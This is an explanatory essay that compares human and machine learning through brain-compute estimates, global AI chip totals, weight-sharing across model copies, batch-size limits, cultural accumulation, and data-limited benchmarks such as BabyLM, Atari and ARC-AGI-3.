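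It is fairer to compare all the world's brains with all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the chips' combined capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough for imitating synapses. At his central estimate, one H100 has enough computing power to match two brains, and 15 million have enough to match 30 million brains, roughly the population of Texas.

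That count dates from January 2026 and is already too low. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, and has found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock was 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and sales kept up that pace, the total would have passed 30 million by the end of September 2026. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a higher count of 21.3 million for the end of 2025, which would put the September total at about 45 million.

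These totals correspond to 60 to 90 million brains, or about 1% of humanity. Here the conclusion depends on the estimate for the brain. If a brain needs 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, the world's AI chips match fewer than a million people. If it needs only 10<sup>13</sup>, they already match six to nine billion, which is about the world's population.

The chip count can overstate the computing power in use. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100s by their maximum 8-bit speed, which chips rarely sustain. Its *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that makers have sold or shipped, some of which may not be running yet. But the count leaves out ordinary computers and phones.

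The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that those 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts of power. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, that is about 330 watts per brain-equivalent, compared with 20 watts for an actual brain. If a brain performs 10<sup>13</sup>, it is about 3 watts, and the chips would be more efficient than the brain.

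### The computation done by evolution

Evolution has already shaped the brain a person is born with, so one could add evolution's computation to the human side of the comparison, although a newborn inherits only what the genome can carry. In a forecast of AI progress based on biological comparisons, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all animals since the first neurons have done about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP of computation. That is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4.

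In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt looked for an upper bound based on energy. They describe their method as taking all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and converting it into FLOP at the rate a human brain or a whole human body achieves. The brain's rate gave them 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP and the body's 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>, both somewhat below Cotra's figure.

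These numbers are hard to derive from that description. Sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts to the Earth, or about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules over a billion years. A 20-watt brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, so that much energy would power more than 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP, millions of times either bound. Unless their model counts only a tiny share of the sunlight, the bounds are much too low. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that they might not have checked it fully, so it is not a good reason to revise Cotra's estimate downwards.

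Lloyd and Reilly use a much broader unit, the "bio-op", which is any small molecular change with a biological function, such as a chemical bond forming or breaking, or a leaf absorbing a photon. They start from the 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> watts that living things capture through photosynthesis, divide by the energy of a bond, and get 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> bio-ops per second for all life on Earth. Over four billion years, that adds up to between 10<sup>50</sup> and 10<sup>52</sup> bio-ops.

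This total is at least a billion times Cotra's, but the two do not conflict, since she counted only the computation done by nervous systems. The choice of unit matters as much here as for a single brain. Lloyd and Reilly set out to check a paper by Philip Kurian. The paper's lower bound was ten orders of magnitude below their result because it counted flashes of light in certain protein fibres. Its upper bound was eight to ten orders of magnitude above their result because it assumed that living things put their entire mass-energy ($E = mc^2$) into computing.

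Lloyd and Reilly describe evolution's 10<sup>50</sup> bio-ops as the training data of natural intelligence. They contrast these with the 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits of text that language models learn from, and suggest that it may be too soon to expect AI to match the sophistication of a nervous system. But this compares operations with data. Measured in operations, the gap between evolution's 10<sup>50</sup> and the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> used to train Grok 4 is still enormous, although most of those bio-ops went into keeping bacteria and plants alive, and nobody knows how many helped to produce intelligence.

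### What a FLOP ratio leaves out

These ratios don't measure how well a learner uses its computation. Carlsmith gives the example of multiplying two 32-bit numbers (about ten digits each) in your head. If this takes five minutes, a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second has used 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP on a problem that a computer solves with one. The brain may waste much less computation on spotting predators, because natural selection favored that skill far more strongly than long multiplication.

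Machines also waste computation. The chip maker Cerebras, which designs hardware to avoid the problem, has claimed that 50% to 98% of the multiplications in neural networks achieve nothing because one of the numbers is zero. Carlsmith's synapse count leaves out silent synapses, so the lifetime comparison counts idle operations for the machine but not for the brain. If Cerebras's range applied to Grok 4, removing the wasted multiplications would cut its lead at the central estimate from 500 times to between 10 and 250 times. If the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, the lead might disappear.

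Computation also does little without the software to direct it. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, more than the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, but nobody knew how to make it do what a brain does. Carlsmith's estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, which real machines often can't. Since 2020, developers have found training methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations, so two training runs with the same FLOP total can produce models of very different ability.

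## Arguments from copying, culture and evolution

A brain stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections. No two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain, and when someone dies, their knowledge is lost except for what they taught others. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls teaching "a slow and painful process". Digital models can share knowledge without it. Thousands of identical copies can each learn from different data, work out how their weights should change, and then all apply the average change. Hinton says this is why chatbots "can learn thousands of times more than any one person".

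That fits Qwen3, which was trained on about 4,000 times as much text as a person could read in a lifetime of non-stop reading, though a large model probably stores closer to a thousand times as much as a person does. Spreading the work is also as important as Hinton says, since a single H100 chip at peak speed would need about 8,000 years to do the computation that went into Grok 4. Running copies of a model on different data is one of the main ways to divide such a job among many chips.

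### How copies pool what they learn

Two copies of a toy model start with the same two weights, 0.50 and 0.20. One copy reads a cookery book, and its errors would shrink if the first weight were 0.04 higher. The other reads a car manual, and its errors would shrink if the second weight were 0.06 higher. Averaged across the copies, these changes are 0.02 and 0.03, so both copies move to 0.52 and 0.23. Each has now learned something from a book that only the other read, although each change is only half as large and the lesson may need repeating.

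In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits. At one bit per character, a spoken sentence of 100 characters carries about 100 bits, so a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences. Speaking them at one every eight seconds would take about 2,500 years. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* summarises a 2025 lecture in which Hinton put the machines' advantage in sharing information at millions of times.

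But most of those trillion bits are not new knowledge. The change in the weights depends only on the old weights, which every copy already has, and on the text the copies have just read, so it can't contain more new information than the text did. If the copies read 17 million tokens between them before averaging, that is at most about 68 million bits. They could send one another the text instead, which would take far fewer bits, but then each copy would have to study all of it. Averaging lets them share the work of studying, whereas people who share a book must each read it to learn from it.

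Averaging also depends on the copies' weights staying close together. Suppose a model answers a question by multiplying two weights, and the right answer is 6. After training separately for a long time, one copy might have the weights 2 and 3 and the other −2 and −3. Both answer correctly, but their weights average to 0 and 0, so the averaged model answers 0. Networks that have drifted apart can instead share knowledge in a way more like teaching, with each learning to match the other's predictions. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), including Hinton, trained two networks this way on separate parts of a dataset. This let them fit very large datasets about twice as fast, and it still helped after ordinary averaging had stopped gaining from extra machines.

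OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean critique of Hinton, asks what happens when one copy's data would raise a weight and another's would lower it. This happens all the time in training, and averaging resolves it by moving the weight in whichever direction reduces the error over all the data. The article's point about timing is better. Hinton has compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. That describes training, but the chatbots people use mostly keep the same weights from one release to the next. They seem to learn during a conversation because the software feeds earlier parts of it back to them.

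### Diminishing returns from more copies

A batch is the data a model reads between adjustments of its weights. If copies of a model average their weights after every adjustment, they behave like one model with a larger batch. A thousand copies therefore let the model read a thousand times as much data per adjustment, but they don't increase the number of adjustments.

A batch works rather like an opinion poll. Asking 1,000 people instead of ten gives a much better idea of what the public thinks, but asking a million instead of 1,000 hardly changes the result. Similarly, a small batch gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should move, and beyond a certain size more data barely improve it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the trade-off:

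$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Here $S$ is the number of steps and $E$ the number of examples a model needs to reach a given performance, and $S_{\min}$ and $E_{\min}$ are their minimum possible values. The critical batch size is defined as $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. A batch $b$ times that size needs $1 + 1/b$ times the minimum number of steps and $1 + b$ times the minimum number of examples.

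| Batch, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times | 1.01 | 101 |

Ten times as many copies make training more than five times faster if they bring the batch up to the critical batch size. The next tenfold increase cuts training time by only 45% and needs 5.5 times as much data. After that, extra copies save almost no time.

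The critical batch size is large. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it by restarting training from saved models with batches of different sizes. The critical size was near zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The curve looked much the same for models with one billion and seven billion weights. The indirect measure that McCandlish and colleagues had proposed was too low by several orders of magnitude for these models.

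*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses another team's formula for the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. In this formula, the critical size grows with the 0.47 power of the training data, or roughly its square root. If that holds for a training set as large as Qwen3's, which is a long extrapolation, the critical batch size is about 54 million tokens. Eighty years of non-stop human reading would then fit into 165 steps. The whole set would take about 670,000 steps, or 77 days at ten seconds a step. Diminishing returns therefore do little to stop machines from surpassing the amount a person can read. They matter more for future growth, because under this formula a hundredfold increase in data needs about 11 times as many sequential steps.

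Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives batch size and number of steps separate terms in a formula for a model's error:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{K^{\gamma}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $M$ is the batch size, $K$ is the number of steps, and the other symbols are constants fitted to real training runs. Increasing the batch size doesn't reduce $C/K^{\gamma}$, the error from having too few steps. The formula can't be right in every detail, because one fit put $L_0$, the error that no amount of training can remove, at about zero, and nobody could predict language perfectly.

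Better training methods can move the limit. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports a run that used Muon, a newer rule for turning errors into weight changes. Its batches held 25 million tokens, twice the size used with AdamW, a standard rule.

Scarce data have the opposite effect. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same text and found that they did best with unusually small batches. Large batches made them overfit sooner, so that they kept improving on the text they had seen while getting worse on new text. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion weights would have to go through 10 trillion tokens of text 214 times, in 340 million steps, to learn nearly everything it could from them. This would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Min calls these figures illustrative, because the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion weights. But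 if the pattern holds, a machine that has to make the most of limited data needs a long time to learn, as people do.

### Lessons and experiments that take time

Some lessons depend on earlier ones. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous essay by a computer scientist, argues that learners must build each inference on earlier ones and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from somewhere else. For example, children learn to add before they learn to multiply, and a second copy of a child would not speed this up much.

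Suppose a tenth of a thirty-year education has to happen in order, and copies can divide the rest between them perfectly. With 1,000 copies the education takes just over three years at human speed, and even a million copies can't bring it below three. Faster machines would need less time. Nobody has measured how much of a machine's education has to happen in order. It could be a small share, since language models learn from training text that they read in a more or less random order.

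Experiments are harder to speed up. A thousand copies could run a thousand greenhouse trials in one season, but they couldn't grow ten generations of wheat in that time. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. *Limits to Learning*, an essay posted online, argues against sudden leaps in AI mainly on the grounds that most new ideas fail and usually only a real-world test shows which. It treats Go as an exception, because a program can generate as many games as it needs. The argument is strong where nobody has recorded the answer and no simulation can be trusted. It is weaker as a general limit, because a better theory or a good simulation can reduce the number of experiments needed.

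### One person or a whole culture

It may also be a mistake to compare machines with one person working alone. *Limits to Learning* draws on *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success less to individual cleverness than to cumulative culture, the knowledge that groups build up over generations. One of his examples is John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. All 129 men who went into the ice died, many of them around King William Island, where Inuit families had long lived. The sailors were no less intelligent than the Inuit, but nobody had taught them to hunt seals through the ice or sew warm enough clothes.

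Henrich also cites tests in which two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration. *Limits to Learning* goes further and calls the difference in individual intelligence between the two species "small to none". The tests don't support that, because the children had barely started to develop. Chimpanzees raised in human homes also have not learned to talk as children do.

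In *Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare* (1996), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson asked why so few animals accumulate culture. Many species have traditions, but these are mostly behaviours that one animal could discover for itself. To accumulate knowledge, animals have to copy behaviour that none of them could have invented alone. The ability to do this is of little use to the first animal that has it, because there is nothing complicated to copy yet.

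The accuracy of copying also limits how much a group can accumulate. Suppose each generation discovers $a$ new techniques and fails to pass on a fraction $l$ of those it knows. The group's stock stops growing at $a/l$ techniques, when losses equal discoveries. With ten discoveries per generation, a group that loses 5% levels off at 200 techniques, and a group that loses 1% levels off at 1,000. Copying a model's weights loses nothing, so a culture of machines would not have this limit, though it would still need to make discoveries.

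People can preserve some of what they know by writing it down, but others still have to read it. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), argued that as knowledge grows, researchers have to study for longer or master a smaller part of it. He found signs of both among American inventors. Their age at first innovation rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and his measure of specialisation rose by about 6% per decade. Teams grew by about 17% per decade, a rate that would double their size in 44 years. Team members have to explain their specialities to one another in words. A model trained on the literature of every speciality avoids much of this burden, and a team of its copies would start with the same knowledge.

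But a culture is much larger than its written record. If eight billion people each say about 10,000 words a day, together they say 80 trillion. Qwen3's training text has about 27 trillion words, so people say that many about every eight hours, and about 1,000 times as many in a year. Almost none of this speech is recorded. Much of it would teach a model very little, but it includes carpenters correcting their apprentices and doctors telling students what the textbook leaves out. By word count, then, language models are far from meeting the pooled claim.

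### Whether a model can exceed the people it learned from

A chatbot is trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of reading, but people made the observations in that text and wrote them down. Critics can therefore object that a model trained on human text may equal human experience but can't exceed it.

This objection, taken strictly, would also apply to people. As *Limits to Learning* points out, Einstein inherited Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the results of the Michelson-Morley experiment. He still produced theories that none of his sources contained.

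The objection also leaves out what a single reader can do with scattered knowledge. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One set showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other showed that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had put these published observations together before Swanson, who suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A later clinical trial gave his suggestion some support.

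No person could consider every pair of published findings, since a million findings make about 500 billion pairs. A model would also need the judgement to pick out the few pairs worth testing, because most are worthless. With that judgement, it could reach new conclusions using only what people had written.

Greater intelligence couldn't supply a measurement that nobody had made. *Limits to Learning* asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Many scientists would presumably take the papers, which would contain results that no amount of thinking could replace.

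### Evolution as earlier learning

People also learn from much less text than models do. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Qwen3's training set has 180,000 times as many. This may be because evolution did much of the learning in advance. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* describes inductive bias as built-in knowledge, which natural selection has improved over many generations.

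Newborn animals offer some support for this. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador notes in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019) that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. They have had no time to learn these skills.

Zador also compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to 750 megabytes. Specifying where one of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses leads means picking out one of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, which takes $\log_2(10^{11})$, or about 37 bits. All the synapses together would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times more than the genome could hold even if it did nothing else. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than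 a full wiring diagram.

A short rule can save a learner a great deal of data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of convolutional networks, long the most common networks for recognising images. They scan a picture through a small sliding window, so they can recognise an object wherever it appears. Without that rule, a network might need examples of cats in every part of the picture. The rule takes a few lines of code and may save thousands of examples, so the genome's small size doesn't show that its contribution is small. The genome's 750 megabytes is also nearly twice what a person would retain over eighty years at Landauer's rate.

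Inheritance explains seeing and moving better than it explains reading or chess. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for natural selection to prepare them for both. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so selection can't have built in much that is specific to reading, yet children learn to read in a few years. The essay suggests that chess prodigies must have some built-in bias for chess, but chess is younger than writing. Anything people inherit that helps them read or play chess must be more general, such as good ways of learning or a tendency to attend to teachers.

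Pretraining gives a model both the kind of structure that people inherit through evolution and the kind of facts they learn after birth, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A comparison of machine and human learning therefore can't leave it out entirely. Every copy of the trained model inherits the result. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, more than 2,600 times the 750 megabytes of the human genome, from which each child has to start again. If inheritance explains why children need so few words to learn a language, a machine with a suitable starting structure should be able to learn one from about as many as a child hears.

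## Experiments that give machines a human-sized amount of data

How much a machine gains from its extra reading depends on $r$, the number of examples it needs for each skill relative to a person. Researchers can't measure $r$ from machines trained on everything developers can find, so they give a machine about as many words as a child hears, or about as many hours at a game as a human player gets, and compare its results with the person's.

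### How many words a child hears

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a range of 2 to 7 million words a year for children's exposure to language. The Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, put the total at about 50 million by age five, the age at which several studies find that children process sentences much as adults do.

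Estimates for older children are less precise. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates to between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. The top of that range looks too high, because over 13 years, seven million words a year adds up to only 91 million, and a million a month adds up to 156 million.

### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A child who hears seven million words a year needs about 14 years to reach 100 million, and one who hears two million needs 50, so the larger limit allows a model more words than a young child hears.

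*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus that the organisers supply. The corpus has 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation. Entrants can use other text if they stay within the word limit.

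The most widely used test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For the human baseline, 20 people judged 335 pairs each. Individually they scored close to 90%, and their pooled answers scored 96%. Bazin and colleagues collected the models' results:

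| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, a winner in 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024 | 71% or 81% | 86% |
| MiniBERTa, trained mainly on Wikipedia | 73% | 80% |
| GPT-2, a standard older design | 66% | 75% |

(They give two different figures for GPT-BERT at 10 million words.) The best model therefore scores within a few points of an individual person, after training on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard. The gains shrink as the amount of text grows. MiniBERTa gained 14 points between one million and 10 million words, and seven points between 10 million and 100 million.

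Models can also gain by rereading. In the first two years, entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked, and the organisers found that more passes gave better scores. Since 2025 the limit has been about ten passes, partly because no child hears the same sentence dozens of times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP in September 2026, well below the 80% reached in 2023. The cap on rereading probably explains part of the drop, and perhaps the two figures for GPT-BERT as well. If so, a learner with a fixed amount of text can gain some accuracy by using more computation.

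Small models do worse on tests that depend less on grammar. In one test, models read about objects moving between boxes and must work out where they end up. The same ten entries scored between 17% and 29%, and guessing would have scored 20% in the 2025 version, which had five answer choices. They scored 36% to 41% on everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5%. The top entry averaged 42.25 over all nine measures, but this is not a mark out of 100 because some of the measures are correlations with human reading times and word learning. An automated research system called Qiushi Engine developed that entry, and the system's makers wrote the report.

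*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports a more favourable result. The winners of the first competition beat Llama 2 on the competition's own tests, although Meta had trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, more than 10,000 times as much text. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 challenge had learned a wide range of constructions (pairings of a form with a meaning), including hard ones. A good design can evidently make up for much of the missing text on tests like these, but Llama 2 would still be the better choice for drafting a letter. An abstract in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* reports that models trained on fewer than 100 million tokens fall short of children in pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

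Children also get answers when they speak, which a model that only reads text does not. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write 331,200 short stories, while a larger model scored each for readability, coherence and creativity. The small model had read 90 million words before this practice, and afterwards it wrote better stories than a model that had read 500 million words without the practice. They conclude that one million words of feedback were as useful as 410 million words of reading.

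That comparison makes the feedback look more effective than it was. A million words is about three per story, presumably the three scores, and it leaves out up to 33 million tokens that the student wrote itself. The teacher whose scores the student had practised to raise also judged the final stories. Still, the student improved from very little outside information. Another student, trained on 900 million words before the same practice, also got better at keeping track of objects, although nobody had trained it for that. Its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%.

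### Forming questions

To turn "The boy who can swim is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front and says "Is the boy who can swim hungry?" A learner who had mostly heard short sentences might conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, and say "Can the boy who swim is hungry?" Both rules work for "The boy is hungry." They give different results only in longer sentences, which children seldom hear as questions, yet children settle on the rule based on sentence structure.

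Noam Chomsky and other linguists have argued from cases like this that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Language models have no such constraints built in, so a model that learned the right rule from only as many words as a child hears would be strong evidence against the argument.

So far none has done so reliably. In an experiment reviewed by Bazin and colleagues, Yedetore and colleagues trained two kinds of network on about 10 million words of conversation with children. One kind preferred the right question in 26% of cases and the other in 15%, so they had mostly learned the wrong rule. In a later experiment, GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words scored 64% to 69% on a wider set of disputed constructions, but did little better than chance on questions. Training on more text within that range didn't help.

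For this skill, $r$ is probably more than one, since 50 million words are enough for a child but were not enough for these models. Today's large models form such questions correctly, but they were trained on trillions of words, hundreds of thousands of times as many as a five-year-old has heard. Few experiments have tested amounts in between, so $r$ could be ten or many thousands.

Bazin and colleagues note that these failures don't prove that children are born with grammatical rules. The experiments tested particular designs, most of them small, on text alone, whereas a child who hears "Is the soup hot?" is usually looking at the soup. The review also found no consistent benefit from training on speech to children, so if that speech is specially suited to learners, these models cannot make use of it. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from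 conversations with children or from Wikipedia.

### Models trained on what individual children hear

BabyLM's corpus is a mixture that no child has heard. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead used recordings from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. They transcribed the speech from 20 English-speaking families and trained separate models on each family's transcripts, on mixtures of families, and on all 20 families together.

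On a grammar test like BLiMP, restricted to words in the recordings, models trained on one family averaged 55% to 58%, depending on the design, while those trained on all 20 families scored 63% to 67%. On tests of general knowledge, every design scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Scores also differed by several points between models trained on different families with similar amounts of speech. The best predictors of a good model included how varied the grammar was and how strongly neighbouring words depended on each other.

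The largest family supplied only about 726,000 tokens of speech, no more than a few months of what a child hears, and all 20 families together supplied 2.8 million. A child who had heard so little language would also fail a written test of general knowledge. The experiment therefore shows how models begin to learn from speech in real homes, but it doesn't compare them with a child who has heard everything said at home for five years.

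### Why children may learn faster as they go

All these comparisons treat $r$ as a fixed number for each skill. Frank argues that children need fewer examples per word as they grow, while language models keep learning at the same pace. If he is right, the gap between them widens with experience.

He used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Their parents had gone through a checklist of common words at least three times, marking those the child said. Frank started from an older model in which each word is a bucket and each hearing adds a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. In his version, the probability that a child says a word is

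$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}, \qquad \theta = \xi + \kappa \log\left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right) + \log H$$

where $\delta$ is the word's difficulty and $\theta$ the child's ability at age $t$. The term $\xi$ is how efficiently that child learns to begin with, $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. The important number is the exponent $\kappa$. The odds that the child says a word grow in proportion to $t^\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 1, every drop is the same size and the odds double when age doubles. If $\kappa$ is larger, later drops are bigger.

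Frank's estimates of the exponent $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. With an exponent of 1, the chance at 24 months would be 13%. With 10.6 it would be 70%, and with 13.3, 84%. The model with acceleration fitted better than the one without it in every dataset. Frank also estimated how often children had heard each word before they learned it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

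He then trained 180 GPT-2 models on between 500,000 and 24 million words of conversation with children. A three-year-old has heard about 24 million words. For each word, he measured how quickly the models' predictions improved as they got more text. The exponents clustered around 1. Each doubling of the text removed about 20% of the error that more text could still remove, in line with the scaling laws for larger models. In children, that share rose as they learned.

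Frank suggests two kinds of cause. Children's memory and speed of understanding improve in these years, so they get more out of each sentence. They also learn how to learn. If a cup and one unfamiliar object are on the table, a child who knows "cup" and hears "Pass me the ladle" can guess that the other object is the ladle. GPT-2 does not mature in this way during training, and it is unclear whether anything in its training corresponds to a child's growing skill at inference.

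The paper is a preprint by one author, and its evidence about children comes from parents' reports of the words their children say. Those words depend on how readily a child talks as well as on what the child knows. Frank also compared statistical models without changing what any child heard, so he cannot say what causes the acceleration.

A steep exponent can also arise without any acceleration in the child's learning. Suppose a child says a word after hearing it 50 times, and every hearing counts equally. Because hearings come at irregular intervals, the chance that the fiftieth has come stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. Around the middle of that climb, the odds grow roughly as the eleventh power of age. However, Frank's estimates stayed far above 1 when he let words differ in how sharply children learn them, and a fixed number of hearings can't explain how children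 learn both a common word like "book" and a rare one like "ibex". So some acceleration seems likely, but the size of the exponent may exaggerate it.

### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a closer comparison, because a person and a program can see the same screen and play for the same time. In *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program called DQN on 49 Atari games using only the pixels and the score. It reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. But it had practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, about 450 times as long as the tester, who had practised for about two hours.

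*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) proposed cutting the program's practice to 100,000 actions, or roughly two hours of play, on each of 26 games. Scores are usually scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0% and the human tester gets 100%. The paper's own program had a median score of about 14%.

Two years later, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported a median of 109% and a mean of 194% for a program called EfficientZero. The program learns to predict what each action will lead to, and uses those predictions to try out sequences of actions before it acts. It also trains repeatedly on its recorded games. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, reached a median of about 129% in 2024. Within a decade, researchers used better methods and more computation per minute of play to bring $r$ on these games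 down from several hundred to about one, or below it.

This result covers only 26 games, which Kaiser and colleagues chose because existing programs could already learn them. That ruled out games that need long exploration before any reward. A median also does not show the games where a program still does badly. And although each program starts from nothing, its designers had spent years finding out which methods work on Atari games, and the two hours do not include that work.

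### What people already know about games

The human tester also started with prior knowledge. Someone who has never played a particular game still knows that ladders are for climbing and that a key probably opens a door. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, including Griffiths, 2018) tested how much this knowledge helps.

Researchers built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders and avoids dangers to fetch a key and reach a door. People finished it in about two minutes, or about 3,000 actions. A reinforcement-learning program needed about four million actions, or 37 hours of play. The researchers then changed how the game looked without changing how it worked. In some versions plain coloured blocks replaced the ladders and enemies, and in others the background made it hard to tell what was an object. People took more than 20 minutes to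 finish the hardest version. Most of the changes made little difference to the program, which had no prior knowledge of things like ladders.

Twenty minutes is about 36,000 actions at the same speed, so hiding the familiar cues cut people's lead over the program from about 1,300 times to about 110 times or less. The remaining lead may come from better learning, or from knowledge that no redrawing can hide, such as the idea that games have goals. The program dates from 2018, so the figure of 110 does not describe current systems. But much of what looks like fast learning is people using what they learned earlier or inherited.

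### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, is meant to remove such advantages. Each of its environments is a small abstract game without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. A system that wins by trying everything earns almost nothing, because the score for each level divides the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions as people gets 1%.

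People can solve all the environments in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The best AI model when the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness is the software that shows a model each screen and carries out its moves. It also decides how much of the earlier play the model can still see, which matters in a long game because a model can read only a limited amount at once. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every developer's model, while its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what Astra keeps in view. The 37-point difference therefore comes from how the same model kept track of its earlier play.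 The 62.7% is the fair figure for comparing models, but the 99.9% also counts as evidence of what machines can do, since a person who plays with a notebook has still learned the game.

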